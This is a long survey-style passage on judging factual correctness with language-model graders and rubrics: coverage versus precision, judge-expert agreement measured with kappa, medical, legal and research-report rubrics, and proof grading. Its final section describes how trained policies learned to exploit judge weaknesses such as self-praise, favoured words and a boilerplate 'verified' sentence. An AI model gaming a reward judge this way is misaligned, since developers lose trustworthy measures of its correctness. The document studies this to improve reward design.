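| She and her husband discovered polonium and radium | yes | yes |
| She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics | yes | yes |
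| She won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry | yes | yes |
| She died in 1934 | yes | yes |
| She organised mobile X-ray units in the First World War | no | yes |
| Her daughter Irène also won a Nobel Prize | no | yes |
| She discovered uranium | no | no |
| She patented her method of isolating radium | no | no |
| The French Academy of Sciences elected her in 1911 | no | no |

The answer scores 10 out of 10 because it meets every correctness criterion the developer wrote, each of which states the right place, element, prize or date. It loses no points for its three false claims because no criterion mentions them. Its coverage is 5/5, but its precision is only 7/10.

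The developer could add negative criteria, such as "says that Curie discovered uranium", but these catch only the errors someone foresaw. A catch-all criterion like "contains no false statements" applies to every claim but gives the judge nothing to check them against.

Precision alone has the opposite weakness, because a policy can score perfectly by saying very little. One remedy is to combine the two measurements in an F1 score:

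$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{coverage} \times \text{precision}}{\text{coverage} + \text{precision}}$$

| Answer | Coverage | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten claims | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.82 |
| Only the first two claims | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.57 |
| Only the five required facts | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Three false claims in ten lower the F1 score by less than a fifth. That may be acceptable for a biography, but a developer grading advice about a drug would probably want to fail any answer with a false claim that could cause harm.

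### Grading claim by claim

To measure precision, the grader has to check every claim, including those the rubric writer never thought of. Usually, a model splits the answer into separate claims, searches for evidence on each, judges whether the evidence supports it, and combines the verdicts. FActScore (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) did this for biographies using Wikipedia, and SAFE (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used web searches.

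Splitting an answer into claims can remove the context needed to check them. If the answer mentions both of Marie Curie's Nobel Prizes and the model extracts "she shared the prize with her husband", the claim is true of the 1903 prize but false of the 1911 one. The score also depends on how finely the answer is split, since "born in Warsaw in 1867" can count as one claim or two.

The search may find nothing, or find a page about someone else. The claim can also bias the search, because a query about Curie's radium patent favours pages that mention one, including any that wrongly say she had it. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, avoid this bias by writing the search queries from the question alone. That works for short answers, but a long answer contains many claims that can't be predicted from the question, so a grader still has to search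 for those individually.

A model that judges support needs a third verdict besides "supported" and "contradicted", because the evidence often doesn't settle a claim. If the reward counts unsettled claims as false, the policy learns to avoid true but obscure facts, but if it counts them as true, the policy can be rewarded for inventing details that nobody can look up.

Finally, an answer can raise its average by adding trivial true claims, even if it still contains serious errors. Adding ten safe statements, such as "Warsaw is in Poland", to the Curie answer raises its precision from 7/10 to 17/20, though its false claims remain. The judge's mistakes also distort the score. If the judge gets 10% of true claims and 10% of false claims wrong, an answer with precision *p* scores 0.1 + 0.8*p* on average. A perfect answer then scores 0.9 and the original Curie answer 0.66, so better answers still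 rank higher, but the differences shrink by a fifth.

Wei and colleagues found that SAFE agreed with crowdsourced human annotators on 72% of individual facts. When they examined 100 of the disagreements, they judged SAFE correct in 76. The human labels were therefore too unreliable to serve as gold labels, so agreement with them is a poor measure of how often SAFE is right.

### When the reference is incomplete

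Feng and colleagues provide newer evidence about the judging step, but only for short answers. They built a grader called FactForm for questions with a list of accepted answers. The judge first checks whether the response matches the list, and a match gets full credit. Otherwise, the judge consults a short note drawn from Wikipedia, and if the note doesn't settle the matter, the judge uses its own knowledge and can give at most 0.75. A false statement about what the question asks cuts the score to a quarter, even if the main answer is right. A program calculates this score from the judge's choices, and the judge's own estimate that the answer is correct makes up a tenth of the final result.

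FactForm was tested on 998 answers to trivia and search-engine questions. Two people looked up the facts for 400 of these, and a third settled disagreements. Judging by these checks, about 30% of the answers that the dataset marked incorrect were factually correct, while only about 4% of those marked correct were wrong. Lists of accepted answers leave out valid alternatives and go out of date, and some contain mistakes. In an audit of 52 questions from an earlier pilot, 11 reference lists were partly wrong.

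The table shows the average credit that four graders gave to wrong answers and withheld from right ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Grader | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the list | 0.010 | 0.821 |
| Judge with the list, yes or no | 0.027 | 0.198 |
| Judge with the list, five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.161 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 |

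FactForm has the lowest average of the two errors, but it gives nearly three times as much credit to wrong answers as the yes-or-no judge does. That trade-off is good for a benchmark but may not be for training, where false positives are the greater danger. Feng and colleagues didn't train a policy with FactForm.

Retrieved evidence accounts for only part of the improvement. Removing the Wikipedia note raised the average of the two errors from 0.077 to 0.087, still well below the yes-or-no judge's 0.112. Much of the gain must come from the structured questions and from letting the judge use its own knowledge when an answer isn't on the list.

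Official answers can also be too narrow. In *Beyond Case Law*, the legal study whose judge rejected about 15% of correct answers, the references were South Korea's National Fire Agency's replies to the public. In many of the wrong rejections, the judge treated a brief official reply as the complete truth and penalised responses that gave more specific detail. The judge also wrongly accepted some generic answers that left out an essential name, such as the ministry responsible.

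Two of the study's authors graded the answers against the official reply and the relevant statutes, and they agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88). They marked 28% of the answers wrong, and the judge accepted about 3% of these. Word overlap was a much worse measure of correctness. Given the correct statutes, the small model Qwen3-8B used more of the official wording than GPT-4o did, but the judge accepted 18% of its answers and 59% of GPT-4o's.

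### Criteria written by physicians

HealthBench, which Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025, applies rubrics to long answers about health. For its 5,000 conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 different criteria. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, each criterion carries positive or negative points, and the grader marks it as met or not met. The criteria cover five axes: accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness and instruction following. The score is the sum of the points for all the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive points. An answer loses points for each fault it commits but gains none for avoiding one, so a harmful answer can score below zero.

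*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench to grade 3,474 of the AI Overviews that Google shows with its search results. There were 41,180 criteria, with a median of 12 per overview. About 70% described content to include and 30% content to avoid. HealthBench therefore measures coverage and penalises errors that physicians anticipated, but a false claim they didn't anticipate may not lower the score, as in the Curie example.

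HealthBench tested its judge, GPT-4.1, against 60,896 physician verdicts on 29,511 responses. It measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate. The judge scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* got 0.707 when it repeated the test on a sample of 3,000. If the two verdicts were equally common and the judge's errors were evenly split between them, this would mean about 71% agreement, compared with 50% from tossing a coin. No judge could get a perfect score, because most responses have about two physician verdicts and the physicians sometimes disagree.

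The test also leaves out most of the rubric. It uses only the 34 consensus criteria that HealthBench shares across conversations, while 85% of the criteria for the AI Overviews each applied to a single conversation. These single-conversation criteria are the most likely to contain a particular dose or diagnosis. They might be easier for the judge to grade because they specify exactly what to look for, but the published agreement doesn't measure this.

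Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, compared judges that used no rubric, the five axes, a few dozen shared criteria, or criteria written for the specific conversation. Judges were best at choosing a physician's answer over a bad one when they used the conversation-specific criteria. With coarser criteria, they often marked both answers as meeting them, which produced ties. But Dhole made the bad answers by having a model follow criteria from unrelated conversations, so many were probably irrelevant rather than subtly false. The experiment therefore tests whether judges can detect irrelevance more than whether they can detect factual errors.

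*Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compares agreement on accuracy with agreement on communication, which none of these HealthBench figures does, though it uses a different medical rubric. Reliability was moderate to high for differential diagnosis, management plans and the accuracy of clinical information, but poor for explaining information clearly and addressing the patient's concerns. People and models may therefore grade facts more consistently than communication, at least when they know the medicine.

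*ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar benchmark in Chinese, reports higher agreement between its judge and physicians than HealthBench does. The judge reached a macro-F1 of 0.844 against one group of physicians and 0.808 against another, with 82,500 verdicts from each group. The two benchmarks use different criteria and cases, so the gap doesn't prove that the newer judge is better. *ClinConsensus* is also explicitly a test of rubric coverage, so it doesn't measure the precision of anything else in the answer.

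### Criteria for research reports

Coverage and precision diverge most clearly in the reports of deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and write long answers with citations. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has 2,593 criteria, written by hand, for 101 research requests, or about 26 for each. One person drafted each rubric, a second revised it with the first, and a third did the final review. All three had a strong background in science or engineering and chose topics they knew, but were not specialists in the subject of each request.

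Weights run from −5 to 5. A weight of 4 or 5 marks a requirement the report must meet to be adequate, and −4 or −5 marks an error that invalidates it. The best agent, Google's, earned 67.7% of the available points with partial credit and 61.5% without it. Nine people also graded the reports, and three judge models agreed with them at a macro-F1 of 0.72 to 0.76 when verdicts were yes or no. Adding a "partially satisfied" verdict lowered this to between 0.53 and 0.57. Verdicts are less likely to match by chance when there are three options, but the drop is still a reason to prefer atomic criteria.

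Agreement also depended on how the criteria were worded. Adding short examples to a criterion raised agreement by 1 to 3 points. Having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered it by about 20 points. Sharma and colleagues attribute the drop to shifts in meaning and emphasis. This suggests a risk for developers who generate rubrics automatically, though the result comes from one method of rewriting.

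A coverage score doesn't measure how many of a report's citations are wrong. In the paper's figures, Google's agent produced 111 citations with 81% accuracy, and Perplexity's produced 31 with 90% accuracy. Google's therefore had about three times as many sound citations, but it also had at least 20 bad ones, compared with about three for Perplexity's. A rubric that checks for required content favours the longer report, and scores did rise with length for Google's and OpenAI's agents, with correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28. Sharma and colleagues think most of this reflects extra information, but they say that only an experiment that varies length while holding content constant could rule out a bias towards long answers.

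A larger benchmark, ResearchQA, has about 21,400 questions in 75 fields and takes its criteria from published survey articles. Its score is the proportion of criteria an answer meets, which *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a measure of completeness. An answer that includes every expected finding could therefore score 100% even if it also includes several invented ones.

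### Criteria that change during training

People who write a rubric before training can't anticipate what the policy will find when it searches the web or what it will make up. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) therefore kept adding criteria while they trained an eight-billion-parameter research agent.

Before training, a program searches the web for each question, and GPT-4.1 uses the documents found to write initial criteria, which stay in use throughout training. At each training step, the policy writes several reports on the same question. GPT-4.1 reads the reports and the searches behind them, then proposes new criteria. Positive criteria reward useful information that the existing rubric doesn't cover, and negative ones penalise behaviour such as copying passages word for word to make citations look accurate. A smaller judge, GPT-4.1-mini, then scores each report on each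 criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1.

To keep the list from growing too long, the method drops any added criterion on which all the reports score the same and keeps those with the widest spread of scores. This suits GRPO but can remove useful checks on facts. If every report repeats the same false claim, they all score the same on a criterion that penalises it, so the method drops that criterion. The criterion would become useful once a report got the fact right, but GPT-4.1 would have to propose it again.

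The team compared fixed rubrics from different sources in short runs of 500 steps. The table shows scores on HealthBench and ScholarQA (a test of summarising scientific literature), and the average score across four benchmarks.

| Rubric used in training | HealthBench | ScholarQA | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 37.5 | 73.4 | 54.7 |
| One general rubric for all questions | 36.0 | 80.6 | 54.8 |
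| Written from the model's own knowledge | 34.8 | 83.2 | 55.6 |
| Written from retrieved documents | 37.9 | 82.8 | 56.7 |

Nearly all the improvement was on ScholarQA, whose questions resemble those used in these runs. On HealthBench, criteria written without a search lowered the policy's score, while criteria based on retrieved documents left it roughly unchanged. Adding new criteria during training raised scores by up to 2 more points on average in longer runs.

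With the full method, the average score across the four benchmarks rose from 53.9 before reinforcement learning to 65.6 after it. All four benchmarks use rubrics, so performance on short questions with known answers is a better check on factual accuracy. The average on those questions rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Rubrics that reward only content that sounds relevant can make a policy worse at finding facts, but training on long reports did not have that effect here.

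The team also built GeneticDiseasesQA, a small test of 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants that scores coverage and citation support separately. Coverage is the share of expert-listed facts that a report includes, and citation support is the share of cited claims that the cited text fully supports. Larger systems built on GPT-5 and Gemini included more of the facts, while DR Tulu was competitive on citation support. Citation support only partly measures precision, because a false claim without a citation doesn't lower the score.

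### When the source is wrong, outdated or missing

A judge that relies on retrieved text inherits the text's errors. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a loosely worded note can lead the judge to accept a wrong answer, and that a falsehood planted on a page would go straight into the evidence.

Outdated sources cause the same problem even when no one has made a mistake. South Korea split its fire safety code into two new codes in 2022. According to *Beyond Case Law*, search engines often still list the old code first because people have clicked on it so often. A judge that relies on such a search could mark the current rule as contradicted and the repealed one as supported. *Beyond Case Law* avoids this by using a collection of the law as it stood on 30 April 2025, but that collection also goes out of date with each amendment. A criterion about a fact that can change should therefore include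 the date on which the fact was true.

The evidence needed to check a claim is often missing. In the FactForm test, the Wikipedia passages didn't settle 212 of the 998 questions, even though the questions were short and about well-known subjects. Legal questions are harder because the answer may be in a document that shares few words with the question. For example, one person asked how to measure floor area when deciding whether a storey counts as "windowless". The fire-safety decree defines a windowless storey but leaves the meaning of "floor area" to a decree under the Building Act. The best search method in the study followed such links between laws, but its first ten results included only 58% of the relevant documents.

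A judge with only the first decree should say that it can't decide. The same study tested whether language models do this by giving them multiple-choice questions that required two linked documents, but supplying only one. GPT-4o correctly chose "cannot be determined" 72% of the time, and four other models did so between 43% and 54% of the time. Further training on legal texts improved two of these models' answers when they had both documents, but made them more likely to answer confidently when one was missing. The models were answering questions rather than grading answers, but a judge with incomplete evidence must also choose between guessing and saying it can't decide, and a wrong guess goes directly into the reward.

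## How far do judges agree with experts about correctness?

Researchers measure a judge's errors by comparing its verdicts with those of experts, but experts also disagree with each other. In 1913, Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent copies of one geometry paper to many schools, and the teachers' marks for it varied widely. A judge's agreement with an expert is therefore easier to interpret when compared with the agreement between two experts who graded the same work.

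### Measuring agreement on scores

Suppose an expert scores five proofs 0, 2, 4, 6 and 7 out of 7. The table compares three imaginary judges with this expert.

| Judge | Scores | Exact match | Mean absolute error | Bias | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly generous | 1, 3, 5, 7, 7 | 20% | 0.8 | +0.8 | 0.94 |
| Accurate, with one bad mistake | 0, 2, 4, 6, 2 | 80% | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.57 |
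| Always gives 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 20% | 2.2 | +0.2 | 0 |

Exact match is the share of scores identical to the expert's. Mean absolute error and bias have the same meanings as for ProofBench. Bias keeps the sign of each difference, so generous and harsh scores can cancel out.

Quadratic weighted kappa squares each difference, so a miss of five points counts 25 times as much as a miss of one. It then compares the result with what chance would produce:

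$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared difference between paired scores}}{\text{average squared difference after shuffling the judge's scores}}$$

For the generous judge, kappa is 1 − 0.8/12.64, or 0.94. For the judge that always gives 4, shuffling changes nothing, so both averages are 6.6 and kappa is 0. This judge has the smallest bias of the three, even though it gives a finished proof and an empty page the same score.

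GRPO uses only the differences between rewards within a group, so a judge can score every answer one point too high without harming training. If it gives every answer the same score, though, the policy learns nothing from it.

### Why raw agreement misleads

For yes-or-no criteria, the simplest measure is the share of verdicts on which judge and expert agree. This raw agreement can be high just because most criteria are met. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

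$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected if both graders kept their own proportions of "met" and "not met" but assigned the verdicts at random. The table shows three imaginary judges that each agree with an expert on 90 of 100 criteria.

| Expert marks as met | Judge marks as met | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
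|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 90 | 90 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| 50 | 50 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |

The judge in the top row approves everything, including all ten failures. The judge in the middle row catches five of the failures but also rejects five criteria that were met.

Correcting for chance agreement lowers published figures by varying amounts. In *LexRubric* (2026), a test on open-ended legal tasks, a judge and three legal experts agreed on 79.36% of verdicts on average, but kappa was 0.589. Xie and colleagues compared the judge that supplied their step-by-step rewards in mathematics with labels from two of the paper's authors. The judge matched the labels on 89.3% of 664 rubric items, with a kappa of 0.76.

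The 94% that Mu and colleagues reported for their grader of refusals is also raw agreement. It would correspond to a kappa of 0.88 if half the replies had the feature being graded, and 0.67 if nine in ten did.

Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is, so comparisons between datasets are rough, and it doesn't show which kind of error the judge makes. The counts published in *Beyond Case Law* give its judge a kappa of 0.74, and nearly all of the judge's errors were false negatives. If the numbers of false negatives and false positives were swapped, kappa would still be 0.74, but the judge would accept 28% of the wrong answers instead of 3%. A developer who plans to train on the verdicts would much prefer the actual judge.

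### Real exam answers

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on 224 student answers from high-school mathematics exams, 16 for each of 14 problems. The problems covered topics such as trigonometric functions, derivatives and conic sections. Each judge received the problem, the student's answer and a reference solution with points for each step.

To measure human agreement, a second person regraded 50 of the answers without seeing the original grades. The two graders gave the same score to 82% of them and never differed by more than one point. The judges agreed with the human graders much less. The judges also graded 224 solutions to the same problems, written by language models imitating students.

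| Judge | Students' answers: exact match | Off by 2 or more | Mean squared error | Model-written solutions: exact match | Off by 2 or more | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 2.67 | 57.8% | 17.4% | 1.42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 2.96 | 67.6% | 12.8% | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 5.28 | 51.6% | 26.9% | 2.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 7.57 | 37.4% | 43.4% | 7.12 |

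No judge matched the expert on more than 38% of the students' answers. Since two people using the same rubric rarely disagreed, vague marking rules can't explain most of the judges' disagreement with the expert.

Mao and colleagues examined 64 answers on which Gemini was off by at least two points. In 26, Gemini and the human graders disagreed about how serious an error was. Gemini often gave credit for work that followed from a wrong calculation, while the human graders did not. In another 20, Gemini was too lenient about gaps in the logic, such as a missing sufficient condition. The remaining 18 involved unusual formatting or skipped steps. Explicitly telling Gemini not to apply the "error carried forward" rule might prevent some of the disagreements in the largest group.

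The results for model-written solutions are more relevant to training, because the policy being trained is also a language model. Every judge did better on these solutions, though DeepSeek-V3.2 did only slightly better. Even Gemini was off by two points or more on about one solution in eight.

Mao and colleagues attribute the difference to the kinds of mistakes people make. Errors in the model-written solutions fell into a few similar patterns, while students' errors were more varied, and the students' next steps were harder for a small language model to predict. Changing the writing style did not close the gap. The human annotations yielded 328 faulty passages in the model-written solutions and 278 in the students' work, so the model-written solutions were not simply cleaner. Transcription errors are another possible cause, since software transcribed the students' handwriting and some of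 its mistakes may have survived the corrections.

### How strict should the judge be?

The wording of the judge's instructions can change the scores as much as the choice of model does. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, used six model configurations to grade 28 students' submissions for a seven-question university exam in discrete mathematics. Their original prompt required explicit evidence and complete justification. This led to harsher grading than the human graders', so they added a version that gives credit for valid ideas despite poor notation or presentation.

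The more generous prompt lowered the average error per question for all six configurations. The best was ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking, whose error fell from 2.29 points to 1.87. Exact agreement with the human scores stayed low, at 22% for the two best configurations. The human scores came from ordinary grading, and there was no second set to show how much two graders would have differed.

Lower error did not always mean better ranking. With the strict prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro's total scores were off by 12.66 points on average and had a correlation of 0.58 with the human totals. The generous prompt reduced the error to 8.00 but also reduced the correlation to 0.34. This can happen when a judge moves its scores towards the class average, which brings them closer to most students' grades but makes the students harder to tell apart. A developer who chose the prompt with the lower error might therefore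 get a worse reward signal. With only 28 students, though, the drop in correlation could be partly due to chance.

### Proofs with planted errors

Ospanov and colleagues planted errors in correct proofs, because the uncontrolled errors in ordinary solutions don't show clearly which errors a judge can detect. For each of the six USAMO 2025 problems, they took the reference solution, chose a target score at random and added errors that would lower the score to that target under the marking scheme. The most common errors were logical gaps (27 cases) and misapplied theorems (18). Two annotators graded each of the 48 resulting solutions.

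The annotators gave the same score to 58% of the solutions and were within one point on 85%. Their quadratic weighted kappa was 0.76. The team then tested 20 models, most of them both with and without the reference solution and marking scheme. The table gives kappa and bias for some of these models, with each grade averaged over 16 attempts.

| Judge | Kappa with scheme and reference | Bias | Kappa with neither | Bias |
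|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 0.69 | −0.67 | 0.42 | −1.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | +0.44 | 0.43 | −0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 0.65 | +0.23 | 0.52 | −0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 0.59 | +0.98 | 0.48 | −0.63 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.49 | +1.33 | 0.39 | +1.56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.43 | +1.50 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.32 | +1.83 | 0.48 | −0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | +3.06 | 0.03 | +0.81 |

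With the marking scheme, the best judge reached 0.69, close to the human annotators' 0.76. The difference could be due to chance, since the comparison used 48 solutions to six problems. Without the scheme and reference, no judge exceeded 0.53. Ospanov and colleagues set a minimum of 0.70, which guidance on educational testing treats as acceptable for automated scoring, and no judge reached it.

The marking scheme made some of the weaker judges worse. Ospanov and colleagues found that these models often failed to follow the reference solution. The models went through the scheme line by line and gave most of the points on each line to text that merely resembled what the line required. In effect, they checked whether a step was present rather than whether it was correct. This problem is easy to see in proofs with planted errors, because most of each proof still looks like the reference.

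The scheme also changed the direction of the errors. In the team's results, 17 of the 18 configurations with the scheme were too generous on average, while 10 of the 13 without it were too harsh. In ProofBench, by contrast, o3 was too generous when it had only the problem. Differences between the proofs may explain this. ProofBench's were complete attempts by models, including polished arguments that never worked. A proof with a planted error is mostly sound, and a judge that finds the error but doesn't know how many marks the other steps earn may treat the whole proof as a failure.

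Planting errors by hand is slow, so the team also had Claude Opus 4.6 write 200 flawed proofs, criticising and revising each one until it matched a target score. Experts regraded 50 of them and agreed with the target scores at a kappa of 0.78. Without reasoning but with the marking scheme, Qwen3.5-27B improved from 0.36 to 0.47 after training on this set. The set includes the USAMO 2025 problems, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with them.

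### Choosing a grade by testing each one

Ospanov and colleagues also propose a grader, MABGrader, in which the model first writes a justification for every possible grade from 0 to 7 instead of producing a score directly. The same model then rates how fair a given grade is from 1 to 5, and the method converts this rating to a number between 0 and 1. Ratings vary between attempts, so the method has to select which grades to check further.

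It treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. After trying each grade once, it repeatedly picks the grade with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_g + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_g}}$$

where *μ̂<sub>g</sub>* is the average rating of grade *g* so far, *N<sub>g</sub>* is the number of times the method has tried it, *t* is the current round, and *c* is 0.25 in the main experiments. The second term is larger for grades with few trials.

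Suppose by round 11 a grade of 4 has ratings of 5, 5 and 2, which average 0.75 after conversion. A grade of 5 has a single rating of 4, which also converts to 0.75. The formula gives 1.07 for the grade of 4 and 1.30 for the grade of 5, so the method checks the grade of 5 next. The method uses more computation on plausible grades than on clearly wrong ones.

The table compares MABGrader with a majority vote over 16 attempts using ProofGrader's prompt. All the judges had the marking scheme and reference.

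| Judge | Kappa, majority vote | Kappa, MABGrader | Bias, majority vote | Bias, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.71 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.63 | +1.33 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 | +1.89 | −0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 | +2.21 | +0.20 |

The paper reports a 26.4% improvement in kappa, which is the average of the four relative gains. The strongest judge gained nothing, so the method mainly corrects weaker ones. It probably helps most when a model grades too generously by default, because the model has to consider the case for a low grade before giving a high one. But it depends on the reference proof and marking scheme, so it can't help with problems that have neither.

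### When a model writes the rubric

These judges all had either a rubric that people wrote or checked, or no rubric. Developers often have a model write the rubric too, which adds another source of disagreement with experts. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 1,147 pairs of replies for which people had already chosen the better one. About a quarter of the pairs cover science and mathematics, another quarter programming, and the rest chat, instruction following and safety.

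The team kept only difficult pairs. In some, the worse reply was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. In others, the final answer alone was not enough to tell which reply was better. Annotators then wrote a rubric for each prompt, usually with four to six yes-or-no items, without seeing the replies. Two people drafted each rubric independently, and a senior reviewer combined the drafts.

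Judges without a rubric did no better than chance (50%). GPT-4o-mini picked the better reply in only 40.2% of pairs, possibly because the selection favoured pairs whose worse reply looks more impressive. Judges that wrote their own rubrics reached about 58%. Zhang and colleagues report a 27% gap in accuracy between the same judges using model-written and human-written rubrics. Extra computation continued to help with human rubrics but soon stopped helping with model-written ones.

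According to Zhang and colleagues, models list explicit instructions well but miss requirements that a person would infer, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly visitors. The correctness of a calculation is a different kind of requirement, and the overall gap doesn't separate the two. The test measures agreement with human preferences, so it is only indirect evidence about correctness. But it shows that a judge can apply every criterion accurately and still choose the wrong answer because the criteria are wrong. Ma and colleagues saw a milder form of this when o3 graded proofs with a newly generated marking scheme.

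### Is correctness harder to judge than style?

The evidence does not show that judges are generally less reliable on correctness than on style. That idea combines three claims, each with some support but also clear exceptions: experts agree with each other more about correctness than about style, judges' agreement with experts falls further below that level on correctness, and judges' mistakes are more often lenient than harsh.

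**Agreement between experts** is high when a reference answer or detailed grading scheme settles most questions. The graders in *RealMath-Eval* and *Beyond Case Law* had such guidance and agreed closely. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* offers the most direct comparison with style, and its raters agreed more on clinical accuracy than on communication.

Experts agree less with each other when correctness requires professional judgment. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of high-stakes professional questions with expert-written rubrics, two experts who graded the same responses agreed with a kappa of 0.589.

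*Unjamming Deferrals*, the small study of a university chatbot, even points the other way. Its three human raters gave the same groundedness score to 90% of answers but the same correctness score to only 56%. After the researchers switched to a full-precision version of the chatbot's model, the raters agreed about equally well on both. But groundedness measures faithfulness to the source, not style, so this study can't settle the comparison between correctness and style.

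The gap between judges and experts is large in some studies of correctness and absent in others. For each study, the table shows how well people agreed with each other and how well the best judge agreed with them. The rows use different measures, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Study and material | Measure | Between people | Judge with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues, students' answers | Exact match | 82% | 38% |
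| Ospanov and colleagues, proofs with a marking scheme | Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| *Beyond Case Law*, legal answers | Cohen's kappa | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| *PRBench*, professional answers | Cohen's kappa | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| *Unjamming Deferrals*, correctness | Linear weighted kappa | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| *Unjamming Deferrals*, groundedness | Linear weighted kappa | 0.87 | 0.40 |

Judges on *PRBench* agreed with the experts as much as the experts agreed with each other. Atomic criteria written by experts probably helped, but the judges also had a lower level of expert agreement to match.

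In the last two rows, the judge's kappa is lower for correctness (0.14) than for groundedness (0.40). But the human raters also agreed less on correctness, and the judge fell short of them by about the same amount on both (0.46 and 0.47). With the full-precision model, which gave better answers, the judge's kappa was higher for correctness (0.46) than for groundedness (0.39). The two versions of the model also differed in hosting and software, so the quality of the answers may not be the only cause of this reversal. With only 43 questions, neither result is a sound basis for a general rule.

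A fair test would have the same judge and experts grade both style and correctness. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) comes closest. For each of 100 samples, three experts and several judges compared two research plans. Judges matched the experts' majority 78% to 84% of the time on which plan better addressed the requirements, but only 50% to 66% on which had the clearer execution. On some criteria, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the experts less often than chance. These results suggest that objective criteria are easier for judges, though addressing a requirement doesn't make a plan factually right. The figures are also raw agreement rates, which depend on how often the experts preferred the same model's plans.

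For behaviour, the 94% that Mu and colleagues report is higher than most figures for correctness, but without a second set of human labels we can't tell how often two people would have agreed. Behavioural criteria, like correctness criteria, range from very easy to very hard for a judge. For example, checking a reply for an apology is much easier than judging whether an explanation is clear.

Two legal benchmarks score correctness separately from other qualities, which makes them suited to a closer comparison of judges with experts. In *BenGER* (2026), which covers German law, one judge scores ten aspects of each solution, including organisation, terminology and whether the result is correct, and human graders check part of the set. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), the grader marks whether an answer raises each issue in a Korean court case and whether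 it reaches the right conclusion on that issue. Leading models from Google and OpenAI agreed well with licensed lawyers on these scores, while weaker open models did not.

Judges are often **too lenient** when they give partial credit under a marking scheme. Most of the judges that Ospanov and colleagues tested with a scheme were too generous, and Gemini gave too much credit in many of its worst errors on students' answers. The judge in *Unjamming Deferrals* also gave higher correctness scores than people did.

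Judges can also be too strict. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* made 12 times as many false negatives as false positives. In a separate test in the research-plan study, judges were systematically stricter than experts about whether a plan met a rubric item, probably because judges and experts treated partly met criteria differently. Sapkota and Murshed's original prompt made the judge too strict even with partial credit. The direction of a judge's errors therefore depends on the scale, the prompt and the material, so a developer has to measure it for the rubric in use.

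## What happens when a model is trained against a correctness rubric?

A judge that does well on a fixed set of answers can still fail in training, as happened with the answer checker that accepted a single "{". A mistake on one answer in a thousand barely changes the judge's agreement with experts, but it can determine what the policy learns.

Suppose a judge is perfect except that it marks any answer containing the sentence "this has been verified against current guidelines" as correct, and one answer in 1,000 contains it. The judge still agrees with experts on at least 99.9% of answers. If each training update raises the odds of that sentence by 5%, then 150 updates multiply them by about 1,500, and the sentence appears in 60% of answers. The judge hasn't changed, but its accuracy on the model's answers could now be as low as 40%, if every answer containing the sentence is wrong.

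Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this kind of search by giving a judge a known weakness. The reward was an ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature: self-praise, certain words, good wishes or a fixed format. They recorded the two parts separately to see when the policy began collecting the bonus without answering better. They trained a small Qwen model on instruction following and medical conversations in eight runs, each with one weakness.

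The policy exploited the weakness in six runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. In the other two runs it never found the weakness, probably because the feature rarely appears in ordinary answers to those prompts. The policy found features sooner when they correlated with good answers early on. In instruction following, the favoured words were about as common in good answers as in bad ones, and exploitation began at step 116. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and the policy didn't start exploiting it until step 478.

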